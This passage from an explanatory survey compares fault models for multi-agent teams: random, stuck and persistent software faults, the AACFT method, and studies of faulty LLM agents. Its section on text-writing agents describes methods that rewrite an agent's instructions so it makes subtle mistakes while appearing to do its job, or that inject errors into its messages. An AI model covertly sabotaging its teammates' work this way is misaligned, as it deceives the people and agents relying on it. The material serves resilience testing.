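Distance alone does not determine how much harm a faulty agent does. On an open grid, an agent that keeps going north soon moves out of its teammates' way, while a random agent stays among them. In the 5 × 5 factory, the agent stuck on "north" would reach the edge after at most four moves and stay there for the rest of the episode, which matters only if another agent needs to pass.

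An agent that acts randomly can do more harm than one stuck on a single action. Suppose four agents must all lift a crate for five rounds in a row, and one of them is faulty. If the faulty agent picks one of five actions at random each round, the probability that it lifts in all five rounds is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. If it picks one action at random and repeats it, the probability is 20 per cent.

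In a single round, though, a random agent and a stuck agent give the same expected reward if each action is equally likely to be the stuck one. The same is true over many rounds if past actions do not affect later rewards and the healthy agents do not react. In 25 rounds of the climbing game, a plan that aims for the 11-point cell averages −158 points when the column agent is permanently random. A stuck column agent would give 275, −750 or 0 points, depending on its column, and these also average −158. A tester who sees only the random result would not learn that a stuck agent can do anything from no harm to severe harm, depending on its action.

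### Software faults that persist

Several software faults make a robot behave more like one with a stuck motor than one with a random motor, even though the hardware still works. Suppose a robot's position reading freezes when the robot is two cells south of a shelf. A policy that reacts only to the current reading keeps choosing "north", so the robot continues past the shelf until the reading updates.

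A delay produces recurring errors. If commands arrive three steps late, a robot overshoots every turn by three cells. A wrong but consistent output can be worse, because the robot's corrections make the error grow. If a configuration file swaps east and west, the robot moves further from its goal every time it tries to return.

*An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) suggests that such causes are realistic. The study found 364 bugs in how parts of robot software built on the Robot Operating System (ROS) interact with each other, hardware and their surroundings. A closer analysis of 121 of these bugs points to configuration and synchronisation between modules as sources of difficulty. A configuration error usually remains until someone corrects it, so the same situation can produce the same wrong action every time.

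Other software faults, such as an occasional lost or corrupted message, are brief, and the fault formula at a low ε may match their frequency and duration. But after such a fault, the robot is more likely to repeat its last command or do nothing than to choose among all its actions with equal probability.

### Training for teammates that stop

Some researchers have trained teams to cope with agents that stop completely instead of acting at random. In *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that suddenly lose the ability to move, communicate and perceive. During training, any agent that could fail might do so at a random step, and it did not recover.

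Their method, AACFT, extends MADDPG with attention, a component that learns how much weight to give each piece of information. The weight that agent $i$ gives to information about agent $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_r e^{\,q_i\cdot k_r}}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of numbers that the network computes from the information about each agent. If the products for three agents are 2, 2 and −2, the first two each get a weight of 49.5 per cent and the third gets 0.9 per cent. The network can thus almost ignore the third agent.

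AACFT uses attention in both the critic and the actor. When an agent fails, the program replaces its observations in the critic with an extreme value that marks them as invalid. Such values can disrupt the training of an ordinary network, but attention can reduce their weight. The actor may still need to know where the failed agent is. In one task, a healthy agent had to collect resources from a failed teammate, and the actor's attention shifted to that teammate's last position until the healthy agent reached it.

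Shi and colleagues describe this as detecting faults automatically, but each agent's observation includes the communication status of every teammate, listed as "normal", "out of communication range" or "fault". The healthy agents therefore don't have to infer who has failed, as they would with EIR-MAPPO. A random agent that still communicates would not trigger the "fault" status unless a separate monitor recognised the fault, so it isn't clear that attention would help against it.

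The second part of the method changes which past steps the team learns from. Steps before a fault resemble each other, while steps after it vary with who failed and when. AACFT therefore ranks the stored steps by how large an error the network makes on them and draws step $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{a}}{\sum_k (1/\text{rank}_k)^{a}}$$

At $a = 1$, the step with the largest error is ten times as likely to be drawn as the step with the tenth-largest error. At $a = 0$, all steps are equally likely. For the first 40,000 episodes, this rule hardly favoured steps after a fault. Later, once the team had learned the normal task, the rule drew those steps up to nearly 30 per cent more often than uniform sampling would have.

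Shi and colleagues compared AACFT with three methods: ordinary MADDPG trained with faults, MADDPG with separate critics for each fault, and M3DDPG, which prepares agents for hostile teammates. Every task had three agents.

| Task after the fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Continue a chase without the failed agent | AACFT did best |
| Continue the chase, with agent 2 failed and nothing to recover | Separate critics did best |
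| Recover resources from agent 3, then continue the chase | AACFT did best, by its largest margin |
| Divide two landmarks between the remaining agents | Ordinary MADDPG came close to AACFT |
| Stop patrolling and begin a pursuit | AACFT learned an effective strategy only with the changed sampling |

These results cover different consequences of the same fault. The failed agent always stops, although the paper claims to handle various types of faults, and Shi and colleagues leave further types to future work. M3DDPG did worse than AACFT in all three tasks where they compared the two, so preparing for hostile teammates worked less well than training with the fault that would occur.

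The timing of the fault had a fairly small effect on the completion rate. AACFT completed 84.1 per cent of episodes when there was no fault, between 77.0 and 80.8 per cent when an agent failed at step 5, 10, 15 or 20, and 84.6 per cent when it failed at step 25. A late fault probably does little harm because many chases are nearly over by then.

The completion rate of MADDPG trained without faults fell from 87.2 to 38.2 per cent when agent 2 failed at step 5. The remaining agents approached the prey, then wandered on the spot while it escaped. AACFT's completion rate was 78.9 per cent with a fault at the same step, but some of that advantage comes from training with faults. The two tests may also have used different versions of the chase.

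### The case for the random model

Despite these differences, random actions can be useful in testing because engineers may have few observed faults to simulate. A new robot has no failure history, and even the drone study found only 152 events in ten years. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults, notes that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a running system. Injecting faults deliberately makes them repeatable. A random-action fault needs no failure records, and another laboratory can reproduce it exactly by using the same random seed.

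The random model also puts the failed agent in many different situations. On the open grid, a random agent visits about 23 different cells in 50 steps. The agent stuck on "north" visits 51, but always the same 51 from a given starting cell. So over many episodes, healthy agents meet the random agent in more places and from more directions.

Stuck faults also require more tests than random actions, which need only one per robot. A team of four robots with five actions each has 20 combinations of robot and stuck action, even before the tester varies when the fault begins. Testing every combination is manageable for a team this size, but it soon becomes impractical with more actions or several simultaneous failures.

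A tester can keep most of these advantages and add persistence by drawing one random action and holding it. This requires only one more parameter, the fault's duration, which the tester could take from a log such as that of the 96 robots. The fault would still not resemble a delay or a drifting sensor, but the agent would undo its own errors less quickly.

### Faulty agents that write text

Language-model agents in a team write messages, code or other text for each other. They have no short list of actions from which to pick at random, and a message of random words would be so obviously wrong that the other agents could easily ignore it, so researchers inject plausible errors instead.

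*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces errors in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it makes subtle mistakes while appearing to do its job. AutoInject adds errors to the agent's messages without changing the agent itself. The tester sets the share of messages that contain errors, which corresponds to ε, and the share of wrong lines in each of those messages. By default, every message from the faulty agent has errors in a fifth of its lines.

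The experiments covered six systems, each with two to five agents arranged in one of three structures. The agents used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts. One agent was faulty at a time, and the others did not know it.

| Structure | How agents communicate | Average loss on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Some discuss the work, and others pass instructions or judge the result | 5.5 |
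| Flat | All exchange messages with each other | 10.5 |
| Linear | Each passes its work to the next | 23.7 |

The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchical systems, 12.1 and 9.2 per cent with the two methods, so the exact figures are uncertain. The paper also tested only two systems of each structure, and one linear and one flat system did only programming, the task most affected by errors. Programming scores fell 22.6 points on average, compared with 4.7 for translation.

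Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same problem. This is redundancy, as in the crate game. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of redundancy and hierarchy, so a flat team whose agents each solved the whole problem might do as well.

Obvious errors sometimes did less harm than subtle ones. In three of the six systems, programming scores rose when the share of wrong lines increased from 0.4 to 0.6, because the other agents noticed the problem and asked for corrections. Most systems also coped better with syntax errors than with code that ran but did the wrong thing. In one case, an agent asked to fix an injected error also fixed an existing mistake. A text agent's nonsense does little damage once the other agents recognise it, but a random agent can block a narrow aisle even if every teammate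 knows it is broken.

Having agents check each other's work removed most of the damage in the tests. In one programming team with a linear structure, AutoTransform reduced the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Huang and colleagues then told the agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector that corrected messages, which raised the score to 75.0 and recovered 96 per cent of the loss. This result depends on the inspector itself working properly.

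GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now old, and the differences between them suggest that the results may not carry over to newer models. GPT-3.5 agents instructed to make mistakes often lost track of the instruction and began to cooperate. GPT-4o agents followed it better, and the average loss from AutoTransform rose from 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 to 18.2 with GPT-4o.

Better models can also help the healthy agents. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that traditional agents tolerated at most two or three malicious members out of seven, while language-model agents still performed well with six. The classical limit for agreement despite Byzantine faults is two out of seven. The language-model agents exceeded it presumably because a healthy agent can check a mathematical answer itself instead of relying on a majority.

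Newer tests take more account of how long a fault lasts. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes experiments that flip two bits in one randomly chosen weight of a language model and leave the damage in place while the agent works through a task. The experiments cover 218 tasks and 6,814 runs, including fault-free runs for comparison. Such a fault resembles a random action that the simulator draws once and holds, because its location is random but its effect persists.

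*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases both its kinds of fault and their persistence on real reports, drawn from 57,240 discussion threads about software that connects agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The faults can be permanent, brief or recurring. In 1,350 runs with two models of different sizes from the same family, the larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. The results suggest that how the surrounding software handles errors matters more than model size.
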